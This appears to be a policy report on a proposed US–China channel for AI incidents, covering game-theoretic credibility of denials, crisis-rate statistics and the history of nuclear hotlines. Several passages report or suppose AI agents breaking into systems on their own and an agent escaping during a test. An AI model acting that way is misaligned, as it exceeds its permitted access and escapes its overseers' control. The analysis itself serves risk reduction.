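The number of AI-enabled weapons in use is growing, but nobody publishes a usable accident rate for them. The OECD monitor's entries for September 2026 include Russian drones with AI guidance and targeting, and what it describes as the first battle between naval drones, in which a Ukrainian drone destroyed a Russian one in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so neither was likely to mistake an accident for the start of one. The risk that concerns advocates of a channel depends on how often American and Chinese machines come close to each other in peacetime, which neither database counts. The databases also don't show how often military decision aids give faulty advice, since outsiders would rarely hear about it.

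### How rivals have reacted

None of the nine break-ins is known to have led one government to accuse another of an attack, but this is weak evidence that such accusations will be rare. Even if the nine were a fair sample of future incidents, the true share that lead to an accusation could be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. And they are not a fair sample, because none is known to have hit a rival government.

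Misreading could become rarer. Officials in Beijing and Washington now have examples of agents that broke into computer systems on their own, so they might consider an accident as an explanation. Investigators also have better tools. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agents' actions in hours, work that would normally have taken days.

But spies are increasingly using AI agents, which makes such incidents more likely. A government that catches one of these agents will have to choose between two plausible explanations, and it may prefer the more alarming one if relations are already bad. The net effect is a matter of judgement.

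Governments have more experience with escalation, and it is fairly reassuring about ordinary hacking. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized web domains that it said Chinese state hackers had used to target American critical infrastructure. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry denied the charge and accused the United States of attacking China's national time service. About a month later, Xi agreed in Washington to set up the AI incident channel. Both governments evidently have a high tolerance for accusations of hacking. This is much weaker evidence of how they would react to an AI agent that cuts off a city's electricity, or a drone that kills sailors.

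### Four years without a crisis

No AI incident is publicly known to have caused an armed crisis between great powers in the four years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four years is too short a time to show that the risk is small.

If such crises happen at random, at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is *e*^(−4λ). The highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about three divided by four, or 0.75 crises a year.

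| True rate of crises | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 96% |
| One every 20 years | 82% |
| One every 4 years | 37% |
| Three every 4 years | 5% |

The past four years would probably have passed without such a crisis whether the average rate was one every 20 years or one every century. Ruling out a rate of one every 20 years with the same confidence would take 60 years without a crisis.

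The calculation also assumes that the rate has stayed the same, which is the point in dispute. If the rate had doubled every year, the earlier years would count for less, and the four years would amount to only 1.875 years at today's rate (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛). The highest current rate compatible with the record would then be 1.6 crises a year. Hardly anyone believes that the risk is that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from what is known about how governments behave, because four years without a crisis is too short a record to rule it out.

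The evidence that incidents are becoming more frequent is strong for break-ins by AI agents, because both real cases and measurements of the agents' abilities support it. Incidents involving military drones are plausibly becoming more frequent too, mainly because there are more drones. Nobody has shown that governments have become more likely to misread such incidents, or to escalate when they do.

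Still, those two shares would have to fall a long way to offset the increase in break-ins. If serious break-ins have become five times as common, the share that leads to a crisis would need to drop by 80% for the risk to stay the same. That seems unlikely in so short a time, so the risk of a crisis has probably gone up, though nobody has measured the starting level, which may have been very low.

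## Why would a rival believe the message?

Suppose engineers at a Chinese ministry find an American AI agent in their network, and Washington calls to say that it escaped during a test. Beijing should expect that call whether the agent really escaped or American spies sent it and would rather not admit it. If Washington is equally likely to make the call in either case, the call doesn't help Beijing tell which is true, however quickly it comes.

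Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. If every denial is cheap talk that a rival has no reason to believe, no message can correct a mistake, and *c* in the earlier formula is zero.

### Why governments discount each other's words

War is destructive, so two governments could in principle avoid fighting by agreeing beforehand on its likely outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do so. Part of the answer is that each government has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and can often gain by misrepresenting it.

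In Fearon's model, a state can announce what it would fight to keep before a rival decides how much disputed territory to seize. If a tough announcement led to a smaller seizure, every state would make one, whether it meant it or not. The rival therefore ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if the state had said nothing.

Fearon's example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

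After an AI accident, only the government involved knows whether anyone ordered it. Blaming a company might not convince a rival that the state wasn't responsible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system mastered the game of Go, Chinese military writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

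Fearon's result assumes fewer options than states usually have in diplomacy. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can back down or stand firm, but can also rearm, find allies or strike first. In that model, an adversary's costless statements can change what the threatened state believes. A threat may provoke rearmament, new alliances or an attack, so a government has a reason not to make one lightly.

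Rivals also seldom want exactly opposite things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. The sender can credibly report only which of several broad ranges the facts fall in, not the exact facts.

Suppose a government rates an accident's seriousness from 0 to 100, and always wants its rival to react as if the accident were 10 points less serious than it is. The rival knows this and corrects any exact figure upwards, so the government understates the figure further. The simplest version of the model assumes that every level of seriousness is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the reaction it wants and the one it gets. The government can then send at most two distinct messages that the rival would believe, "below 70" and "above 70". If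 the government wanted the accident treated as only 2 points less serious, the two sides could use five grades. At 25 points or more, they could communicate nothing.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, and nothing when they are directly opposed. Governments can therefore communicate most easily about incidents that harm them both, though a government whose own laboratory built the runaway system may still be vague about where it came from.

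### When both sides would rather not fight

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot first because he fears the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

An AI accident is more like a false alarm than a quarrel over territory. An innocent government wants its rival to know the truth, and the rival wants to know it too, since it would gain nothing from a war over a mistake. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay dating from 1960, argues that the common interest in avoiding false alarms "does not depend on trust and good faith".

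*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses a model to show how much damage fear can do and when talk can undo it. Two leaders each choose whether to attack, without knowing how costly the other finds attacking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leader gains 1 by surprising a rival and loses 9 by being surprised, and that the cost of attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Only 10% of leaders would then attack a rival they knew to be peaceful. But everyone else has to allow for that 10%, so the next most aggressive leaders attack in self-defence. The rest must then allow for them as well, and the process stops only when half of all leaders attack.

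In a harsher version of the model, even the most peaceful leader would lose more by being surprised than by attacking, so without communication everyone attacks. Yet messages that carry no penalty, even if false, can bring the chance of conflict close to zero, provided that truly hostile leaders are rare enough. This works because most leaders want to use messages both to calm the rival and to learn what the rival will do. Hostile leaders care only about calming the rival, because they will attack anyway. Moderately suspicious leaders care so much about predicting the rival's next move that they speak harshly, which makes that move predictable. This leaves peaceful leaders and a few hostile liars speaking softly, and if the liars are few enough, a peaceful leader can reasonably believe soft words.

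If hostile leaders are common, no message can persuade a peaceful leader to hold back. So reassurance works best when the listener already thinks an attack is unlikely, which is when it is least needed. A denial that would convince Chinese leaders in a quiet month might fail during a blockade of Taiwan.

Schelling thought that words alone would be enough in only a few cases. One was an accidental nuclear explosion on a Soviet base. Moscow could help by telling Washington at once that it knew the explosion was an accident and didn't take it for an American attack. In this case the victim makes the call, to reassure the other side about what the victim will do next. The Chinese ministry could likewise use a channel to tell Washington that it had found an agent, suspected an accident and would wait for an explanation. Otherwise, American officials might learn of the incident from China's response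 to it.

Schelling argued that in most other cases, a government would need some way to prove certain facts. Arrangements for proving facts differ from those for catching cheats. A bomber crew planning a surprise attack avoids the other side's radar, while a crew that wants to reassure the other side can fly back and forth in front of it.

### How far a message should shift suspicion

An example with invented figures shows how much difference proof can make. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 40% chance that the agent in the ministry's network was a deliberate attack. They expect Washington to issue a denial without proof 90% of the time after an accident, but only 60% of the time after an attack, because some attackers would rather say nothing and some want the victim to know who did it.

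Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once the denial arrives. It divides the probability of an attack followed by a denial by the total probability of a denial:

(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.24 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 31%

Of 100 such intrusions, 40 are attacks and 60 are accidents. A denial follows 24 of the attacks and 54 of the accidents, so 24 of the 78 denials the analysts hear would be lies.

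The same calculation works for a message with technical details that China can check, such as the agent's instructions and a list of the machines it reached. Suppose Washington would send such a message after 70% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, because an attacker would find the details hard to produce.

| What China receives | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Chance that it was an attack |
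|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 90% | 60% | 31% |
| No denial, when it expected one | 10% | 40% | 73% |
| Detail it can check | 70% | 10% | 9% |
| No such detail, when it expected some | 30% | 90% | 67% |

If an attacker were as likely as an innocent government to issue a denial, as in Fearon's model, the denial would leave suspicion at 40%.

How much a change in suspicion matters depends on how suspicious the receiving government must be before it acts. In one of Schelling's games, each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised and 0 if both attack. A government with those payoffs should hold back while it puts the chance of an attack below 50%. If the Chinese put it at 40%, they would already be holding back, so neither message would change their decision, though an unexpected silence might. During a blockade they might tolerate a risk of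 only 20%, and then the detailed message would reassure them enough to hold back but a bare denial would not.

Detail that holds up when checked is usually worth more than speed alone. Speed still matters, because evidence is useless if it arrives after missiles have been launched, but a government under less pressure can wait for it. Schelling (1960) pointed out that accidents lead to war only through somebody's decision, and that a country whose forces can survive a first strike has less need to decide quickly. A hurried denial may then be useful mainly for gaining the few hours needed to collect the logs.

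A channel would also make silence more suspicious. Without one, officials might fail to get in touch 80% of the time after an accident and 85% of the time after an attack, so silence would raise suspicion of an attack only from 40% to about 41%. Once the two governments have a channel and expect each other to use it, silence raises that suspicion to 73%. This helps if the silent government is guilty, but is dangerous if it is innocent and hasn't heard what happened. That could easily have been the case in July 2026, when OpenAI took ten days to explain its agents' break-in.

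A channel can't lower a rival's average suspicion, either. In the example, China has a 78% chance of receiving a denial and a 22% chance of silence, and its suspicion averaged over both outcomes is still 40%. But the channel can bring suspicion closer to the truth. After real accidents, average suspicion falls to 35% with bare denials and to 26% with checkable detail. After real attacks, it rises to 48% with bare denials and to 61% with checkable detail.

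Governments could agree on a holding message to send when they don't yet know what happened. It would say only that officials had seen the event and were investigating. An attacker could send the same message, so it should barely reduce suspicion, but it would stop the other side from treating a slow investigation as a sign of guilt.

The most important guess in the table is that attackers can supply convincing detail only 10% of the time. A capable intelligence service might prepare false logs before attacking. If its logs were convincing 40% of the time, the detailed message would lower suspicion only to 28%, which is hardly better than a bare denial.

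### What makes a message credible, and what it gives away

A rival has more reason to believe a message the harder it would be for an attacker to send, compared with an innocent government. Most ways of creating that difference also give the rival useful information.

The most direct proof is a fact that the receiver can verify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a sender can lie freely, with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. An agent's logs come close to verifiable disclosure if China can compare them with its own server records. For a limited war, Schelling suggested another kind of proof, showing that the other forces that would join an all-out attack are staying where they are. The equivalent after a stray drone would be keeping a squadron visibly on deck.

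Sharing such facts can put the sender at risk. Logs that show how an agent got into a Chinese ministry may also show how to get into an American bank that runs the same software. Giving Chinese officers a drone's planned route and remaining fuel shows them how American drones behave when they lose contact. Fearon describes a similar problem before the war of 1904, when Japan knew that its forces were better than Russia believed. Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

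A sender can also make a visible sacrifice, such as shutting down the system involved. In Fearon's account, governments often make sacrifices to show that they are willing to fight, for instance by mobilizing troops, which can itself raise the risk of war. To reassure a rival, the act has to make a guilty sender lose much more than an innocent one. An innocent operator that switches off its agent loses a few days' work, while an attacker loses the operation. A shutdown is therefore more convincing while the agent is still trying to reach a power grid than after it has copied its target files. It also shows the rival that the off switch works, how long it takes and which other systems stop with it.

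Public statements can also be risky to make, because a leader who denies an attack on television will suffer if evidence of one turns up. Patell and Guest call this "tying hands" and doubt that it would be enough to convince a rival when the stakes are very high. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a rival if the deception worked.

A record of true warnings makes the next one easier to believe. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may expect a government that has told the truth to keep doing so, and that a government with a reputation for honesty has something to lose by lying. Fearon also accepts that reputation can make announcements credible if the two sides deal with each other often enough in similar situations. Serious AI incidents are too rare to provide that repetition, so most of the record would have to come from minor ones. The post-incident reviews that Godek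 and Elmgren propose would help, because each side could compare what the other had told it with what investigators later found.

But a patient attacker could report small accidents honestly for years and then tell one large lie. Governments also change, and a new president's officials may not inherit the trust their predecessors earned. The reports would also give the rival a list of the sender's failures, which might show where the sender's systems are weakest.

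A format agreed beforehand is easier to arrange but does less by itself to make a message believable. Elmgren and Koh want a standard template based on existing ones, such as the OECD's common reporting framework. It would reduce confusion over terms, and a government could not leave out an awkward fact without leaving an obvious blank. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests using a few broad grades of severity, since rivals would not believe finer ones. But blanks also reveal what the sender can't monitor, and a forger can learn from the template which evidence to prepare. The most useful fields would therefore be those that the receiver can compare with its own records.

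Governments would have to work out much of this in advance. Schelling recommended giving inspection systems more capacity than they normally need, because two governments in a crisis might suddenly want to prove things to each other and have no time to arrange a way to do it. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* recommends practising costly signals in exercises with competitors as well as allies. It also warns that such signals put transparency in tension with privacy and security.

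Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel and use other means to handle clearly adversarial incidents, those that governments attribute to a state. The channel would then cover only subjects on which the two governments' interests mostly agree, where talk works best according to the theory. But on the first day, nobody can tell whether the agent in the ministry's network counts as an adversarial incident. If Chinese officials had to settle that before using the channel, they would miss the period when an explanation could do the most good. They could avoid this by exchanging logs first and letting each side draw its own conclusions.

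## Have hotlines and accident warnings worked elsewhere?

Hotlines and accident warnings have cleared up some misunderstandings, but nobody has shown that one of them prevented a war. The best-documented successes are modest, such as a message explaining why American planes had taken off or half an hour's notice of a missile launch. Governments have also used hotlines to threaten each other, and they have sent accident warnings late, to the wrong office or not at all.

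| Event | What one side sent | Did it reach the people who needed it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the USS *Liberty*, 1967 | An American explanation for planes flying towards Egypt | Yes, in seven minutes | Moscow passed it on to Egypt |
| Last day of the Six-Day War, 1967 | A Soviet threat of military action | Yes | Tension rose, then fell as the leaders kept writing |
| Broken ceasefire, 1973 | A Soviet protest | Yes, and Nixon answered in 34 minutes | Little at first, because the fighting went on |
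| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Notice weeks before the launch | It reached Moscow but not the radar crews | Nothing; the alarm went up to President Yeltsin |
| Air strike on Syrian troops, 2016 | A Russian call to say that the target was wrong | Yes, after 27 minutes | The strike stopped |
| Election interference, 2016 | An American warning | Yes | Unclear |
| Pneumonia in Wuhan, 2019–20 | Chinese answers to questions from the World Health Organization | Yes, after about two days | The organization had already seen a public notice |
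| Indian missile in Pakistan, 2022 | Reportedly nothing until well after it landed | No | Pakistan held back anyway |
| Russian missile launch, 2024 | Notice about 30 minutes ahead | Yes | Washington knew what to expect |

### Messages between Washington and Moscow

The 1963 hotline carried text because its designers feared that leaders might speak rashly on the telephone or that interpreters might make mistakes. Its first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. Until then the American and Soviet governments had used it once a year for New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a web history. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so when a message arrived from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, the US defence secretary had to have the line extended to the White House for President Johnson.

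The next day, Johnson objected to Soviet media reports that Americans were taking part in the war, and reminded Kosygin that Moscow knew where the American aircraft carriers were (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). American diplomats had already complained about the reports, with little effect. This time the Soviet government checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the reports stopped. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts this as a nearly perfect use of the line. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept refuting a charge that Moscow had dropped.

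Two days later, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American ship off the Egyptian coast, and the US Sixth Fleet sent armed planes towards it. Observers might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. At 11:17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship by mistake and that the planes were coming only to investigate. Within an hour of receiving the message, Kosygin replied that he had passed it on to Egypt's president.

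Other American records of that morning, published with *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*, make the exchange look less impressive. A State Department official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with much the same explanation an hour earlier. The fleet had ordered the planes back at about 10:40, so Johnson was explaining a flight that was over or nearly over. He also didn't mention that the fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship. Still, the hotline took the explanation straight to Kosygin, which the telephone call couldn't do. The American ambassador in Moscow thought that it had made a big impression there.

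On 10 June, Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. He wrote that if Israel didn't stop fighting within hours, the Soviet Union would take any necessary action, including military action, and the superpowers might clash. Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria but kept his written replies calm, and the crisis passed once Israel had taken the Golan Heights and stopped fighting. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), a survey of how such lines have developed, concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. The threat certainly intensified it, but Kosygin could have sent that threat by other means, and the hotline let Johnson answer before the Soviet leadership acted on it.

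A fast link also didn't make the governments at either end work faster. On 6 June, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told an American diplomat about a message he believed Kosygin had sent the night before. Moscow didn't transmit it until an hour and a half after that conversation, about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently decided what to say.

By the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, ordinary diplomatic channels were faster than the hotline. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged 30 messages that month, only eight of them by hotline (Simon and Simon, 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). On 23 October, Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel had broken a ceasefire the superpowers had just arranged (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Nixon answered 34 minutes after the first copy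 of his message arrived and promised to insist that Israel comply.

The fighting continued, partly for a reason no hotline could have fixed. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that has published many of the American records, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had given Israel a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire. Brezhnev therefore had good reason to be suspicious, and a prompt, friendly reply did not change that.

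The most dangerous message of that war arrived on the evening of 24 October, and Simon and Simon do not count it among those sent by hotline. Brezhnev proposed a joint Soviet-American force for the Middle East and said that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to act alone. He seems to have expected Nixon to read this as a plea, but the Americans took it as a threat, raised the alert level of their forces and did not reply for eight hours. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, draws on newly declassified documents and attributes the scare to bad crisis management.

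Two days later, Brezhnev used the hotline again. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon promised to ask Israel to let food and medical supplies through to a trapped Egyptian army. Seven hours later, he reported that a convoy had arrived. American pressure on Israel was already working by then, so using the hotline rather than another channel may have made no difference.

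Jimmy Carter used the hotline more freely than any president before him. Simon and Simon (2024) point out in *Emotion norm violations in small communities* that he began six exchanges with Brezhnev between 1977 and 1980, none about a confrontation likely to end in nuclear war between the two countries. The first was about arms control talks. The Soviets replied through ordinary channels and privately asked Carter not to use the line that way again. An exchange about the civil war in Lebanon went well, with each leader asking the other to restrain an ally. But when Carter demanded that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, Brezhnev sent a reply that ignored the demand, and Carter called it false on television. Simon and Simon argue that these exchanges weakened the unwritten rules that made the hotline useful, such as keeping messages private and looking for a joint solution.

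The United States and Russia agreed on a separate link for cyber incidents in 2013. According to some press reports, American officials used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election; according to others, they used the leaders' hotline. The message arrived, but hackers working for Russia had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. American officials saw no tampering with the vote count, but they couldn't tell whether the warning had prevented it, because President Obama had also confronted Vladimir Putin in person in September, and nobody knows whether Russia had planned to go further.

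### What researchers can and can't infer

Very few researchers have studied how leaders used a hotline. In their 2017 article, Simon and Simon compared the content, tone and urgency of each 1967 message in American archives with the purpose for which the two governments had built the line. Johnson had told Kosygin soon after the war that the hotline had helped to ease the situation. Simon and Simon found only partial support for this. The Soviets used the line to share information, but also to stall, assign blame and threaten, and they had not used it during the three weeks of rising tension before the war.

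The 2020 article covers both wars and uses process tracing, which means following a chain of decisions through documents to see how one led to the next. It argues that the hotline's main value is symbolic. Leaders who use it signal that they will act for a while as if they trusted each other, which helps each believe what the other writes.

The two articles draw different conclusions from the same messages. According to the first, Moscow saw the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many, while according to the second, the hotline worked because it had special significance. Some messages support each view, and the shortage of Soviet records makes it hard to choose between them. Simon and Simon also studied only crises that ended peacefully. They defend this as a way to find possible causes early in a line of research, and accept that deterrence and the local military balance also help explain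 the outcomes.

No hotline message from 1967 is known to have corrected either leader's belief that the other was attacking. Kosygin never believed that American planes had joined the war, and there is no sign that he was worried about the planes sent to the *Liberty*. The hotline may have prevented such fears from arising, but that is harder to prove than a change of mind.

Even the number of uses is uncertain. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that the superpowers used the hotline dozens of times, while Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War. Both can be right, because one episode can include many messages, and the two wars and the Carter years alone account for about 40. Other uses may still be secret. Ruhl says hotlines are hard to assess because of this secrecy and because nobody can rerun history without one.

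The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the hotline worked, for the same reason that four years without an AI crisis were weak evidence. Suppose each of the 11 episodes carried a 2% risk of war without the hotline and a 1% risk with it. The chance of avoiding war in all of them would be about 80% without the hotline and 90% with it. So a hotline that halved the risk each time would leave almost the same record as one that did nothing.

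Comparing countries that have hotlines with countries that don't wouldn't settle the matter either. In Miller's list, every agreement except the one between Greece and Turkey includes at least one nuclear-armed state. Such states have unusually strong reasons to avoid war with each other, but their rivalries are unusually dangerous, so a simple comparison could make hotlines look better or worse than they are. Some agreements, such as the line the United States and India announced in 2015, are mainly a sign of friendship. Others haven't been put into practice. India and China, for example, agreed in 2010 to set up a line and were still arguing about the details years later.

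### Warnings about accidents

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 requires each government to tell the other about weapons accidents and planned missile launches, and also if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. That seems to include at least some false alarms, but there is no public sign that either side ever reported one under the agreement. In November 1979, a training tape made American computers show a Soviet missile attack, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter in alarm after the news came out. Stanislav Petrov dismissed a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and the Soviet Union kept it quiet until after the Cold War.

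Moscow was more open in October 1986, when a fire broke out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. The Soviet government told Washington the next day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The US Navy would probably have noticed a burning submarine anyway, whereas no American could see Petrov's screen. Governments have much more reason to explain a failure that a rival is about to discover than to reveal one the rival would otherwise never hear about.

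Advance warning failed to prevent a false alarm in January 1995, when Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had done its part by notifying Russia and other countries weeks earlier. The notice reached officials in Moscow but not the radar crews, who saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from them. Analysts disagree about how close this came to disaster, and some doubt that anyone seriously considered firing back.

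In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The two armies had a hotline between their directors of military operations, but India reportedly didn't use it, and publicly admitted the accident only two days later, after Pakistan's military had announced the intrusion. The two countries had also agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but the agreement covered only planned tests of ballistic missiles, so it didn't apply to an accidental cruise missile launch. No explanation came through a channel in time to account for Pakistan's restraint.

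Two international agreements impose similar duties on most of the world's governments. Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, drawn up after Chernobyl, a state must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), if a release of radioactive material could cross a border and matter to another state's safety. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew the source, and none said they did. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the convention may not have required any state to report the release.

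The International Health Regulations of 2005 require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to respond within 24 hours to reports from other sources. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January. Chinese officials didn't confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, which was the fact other governments most needed.

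Honest notice can also harm the country that gives it. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, very soon after finding it, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Health ministries will remember those bans when deciding whether to report the next variant. The regulations allow the WHO to use other sources partly because governments have reasons like this to delay. Without that power, the WHO would have learned of the Wuhan cases later.

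### Do routine channels last better?

Channels that carry routine, narrow, technical notices seem to survive bad relations better than lines kept only for emergencies. The best example is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Miller describes them as an attempt to build an institution around the idea of the hotline. Their staff work around the clock and pass on the notices that arms control agreements require. In November 2024, while American weapons were helping Ukraine fight Russia, Russia used the centres to notify the United States about half an hour before it fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed receiving the notice.

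India and Pakistan have a similar habit. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear sites that each has promised not to attack. Their military officers also use a hotline for regular calls about the disputed border in Kashmir. In May 2025, after four days of air and missile strikes, Pakistan's director of military operations used it to call his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that firing would stop about an hour and a half later. American and other diplomats had pressed both governments to stop, so the call may only have conveyed a decision that the diplomats had brought about, but the line worked and officers on both sides knew whom to call.

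Regular use helps because staff who send a notice every week discover broken equipment and outdated contact lists. If a line carries only New Year's greetings, its terminal can be in the wrong building for years.

Regular use doesn't guarantee that a channel will last. The two Koreas have used their line for daily calls, but North Korea repeatedly stops answering when relations worsen, as it did in April 2023. Russia and the United States exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START nuclear treaty before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia said at the time that it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those were the notices whose absence could most easily cause a false alarm, and Russia had nothing to gain from Americans mistaking a launch for an attack.

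A channel can also last for decades and still fail when it is needed. The Norwegian notice was as routine and technical as any, but it failed because nobody in Moscow passed it to the radar operators. India and Pakistan's agreement on missile tests has lasted partly because it requires so little, and it did not cover the 2022 accident. Durability may even be a sign that a notice is easy to send. Telling a rival about a planned launch reveals little and embarrasses nobody, unlike telling it that a missile has gone astray.

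The American and Russian military line in Syria is a harder test, because officers used it for unexpected events as well as planned ones. By 2017 they were using it as often as ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites. In September 2016, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, believing them to be Islamic State fighters. It had told the Russians about the strike beforehand but given them the wrong location. A Russian officer who saw the error called the line, found that his usual American contact was away from his desk, and chose to wait for him. The coalition stopped after the message got through, but American investigators found that this took 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 attacks.

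This is probably the clearest public case of a message correcting a dangerous mistake between two nuclear powers' forces while the mistake was still happening. It also shows how a busy channel can depend too heavily on one person. The Russian caller had an advantage that a government explaining its own accident would lack, because he was reporting the Americans' own error and they could check it against their intelligence.

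In February 2018, the Russian military gave a false or at least misleading answer over the same line. Several hundred fighters, including many Russian mercenaries, were advancing on a base in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. When the Americans called, the Russian military said the fighters were not its people, and American aircraft then killed many of them. The line still helped the two governments avoid a wider fight, because the denial let the Americans attack the fighters without treating them as any country's soldiers.

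These cases suggest keeping routine messages about AI incidents off the leaders' hotline. Carter found that a head of state's line loses some of its force when he uses it for ordinary business. The officers in Syria handled small problems every day and were better placed to handle a large one. But most of the routine notification arrangements that have lasted cover events that a government has planned. An AI agent's escape would be unplanned and embarrassing, like India's stray missile or Petrov's false alarm, and governments have been slowest to report accidents of that kind.

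## Why has China often not answered American calls?

Chinese officials have often been slow to answer American calls in a crisis, and in 2023 they refused one. This is probably because Chinese leaders often see little to gain from talking early, and nobody below them can talk until the leaders have decided what to say. Faulty equipment doesn't explain it, because officials have answered test calls and handled routine business on the same lines.

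### The record since 1999

Accounts of the early crises disagree about whether China refused calls, delayed them or let them ring. This is again partly because "hotline" in these accounts can mean the leaders' line, the DTL or an ordinary call to a ministry.

On 7 May 1999, NATO bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the alliance had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply building. Washington and Beijing had opened a direct line between their leaders about a year earlier. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland write that President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. Beijing received the American explanation anyway. *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, Kan's 2014 report for Congress, records that the US secretary of state wrote to the Chinese foreign minister the day after the bombing to say that it was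 a mistake. China still suspended military contacts and kept US Navy ships out of Hong Kong until September.

The accounts differ more over the collision near Hainan in April 2001. Freeman and McFarland say that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, said in 2022 that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Elmgren and Koh again mention unanswered calls on the leaders' line, but Pacific Forum says nobody used that line. The more detailed accounts describe calls from the embassy, so the unanswered calls probably came from there.

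In 1997, when Prueher commanded American forces in the Pacific, a Chinese officer asked him what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. He replied, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." By 2001 he had the numbers, but according to Kan, neither China's foreign ministry nor its military would pick up or call back.

The DTL worked well at first. In May 2008, an American admiral used it to tell a Chinese general about two transport planes bringing supplies to earthquake victims in Sichuan. The following March, Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, told a reporter that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." She said officials from the two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. Her account, carried by the Nepali news site Setopati, seems to conflict with US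 defence secretary Robert Gates's statement that he had not used the hotline, but both can be true if somebody else made the call. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said the Chinese answered test calls but were very reluctant to use the line for anything of substance.

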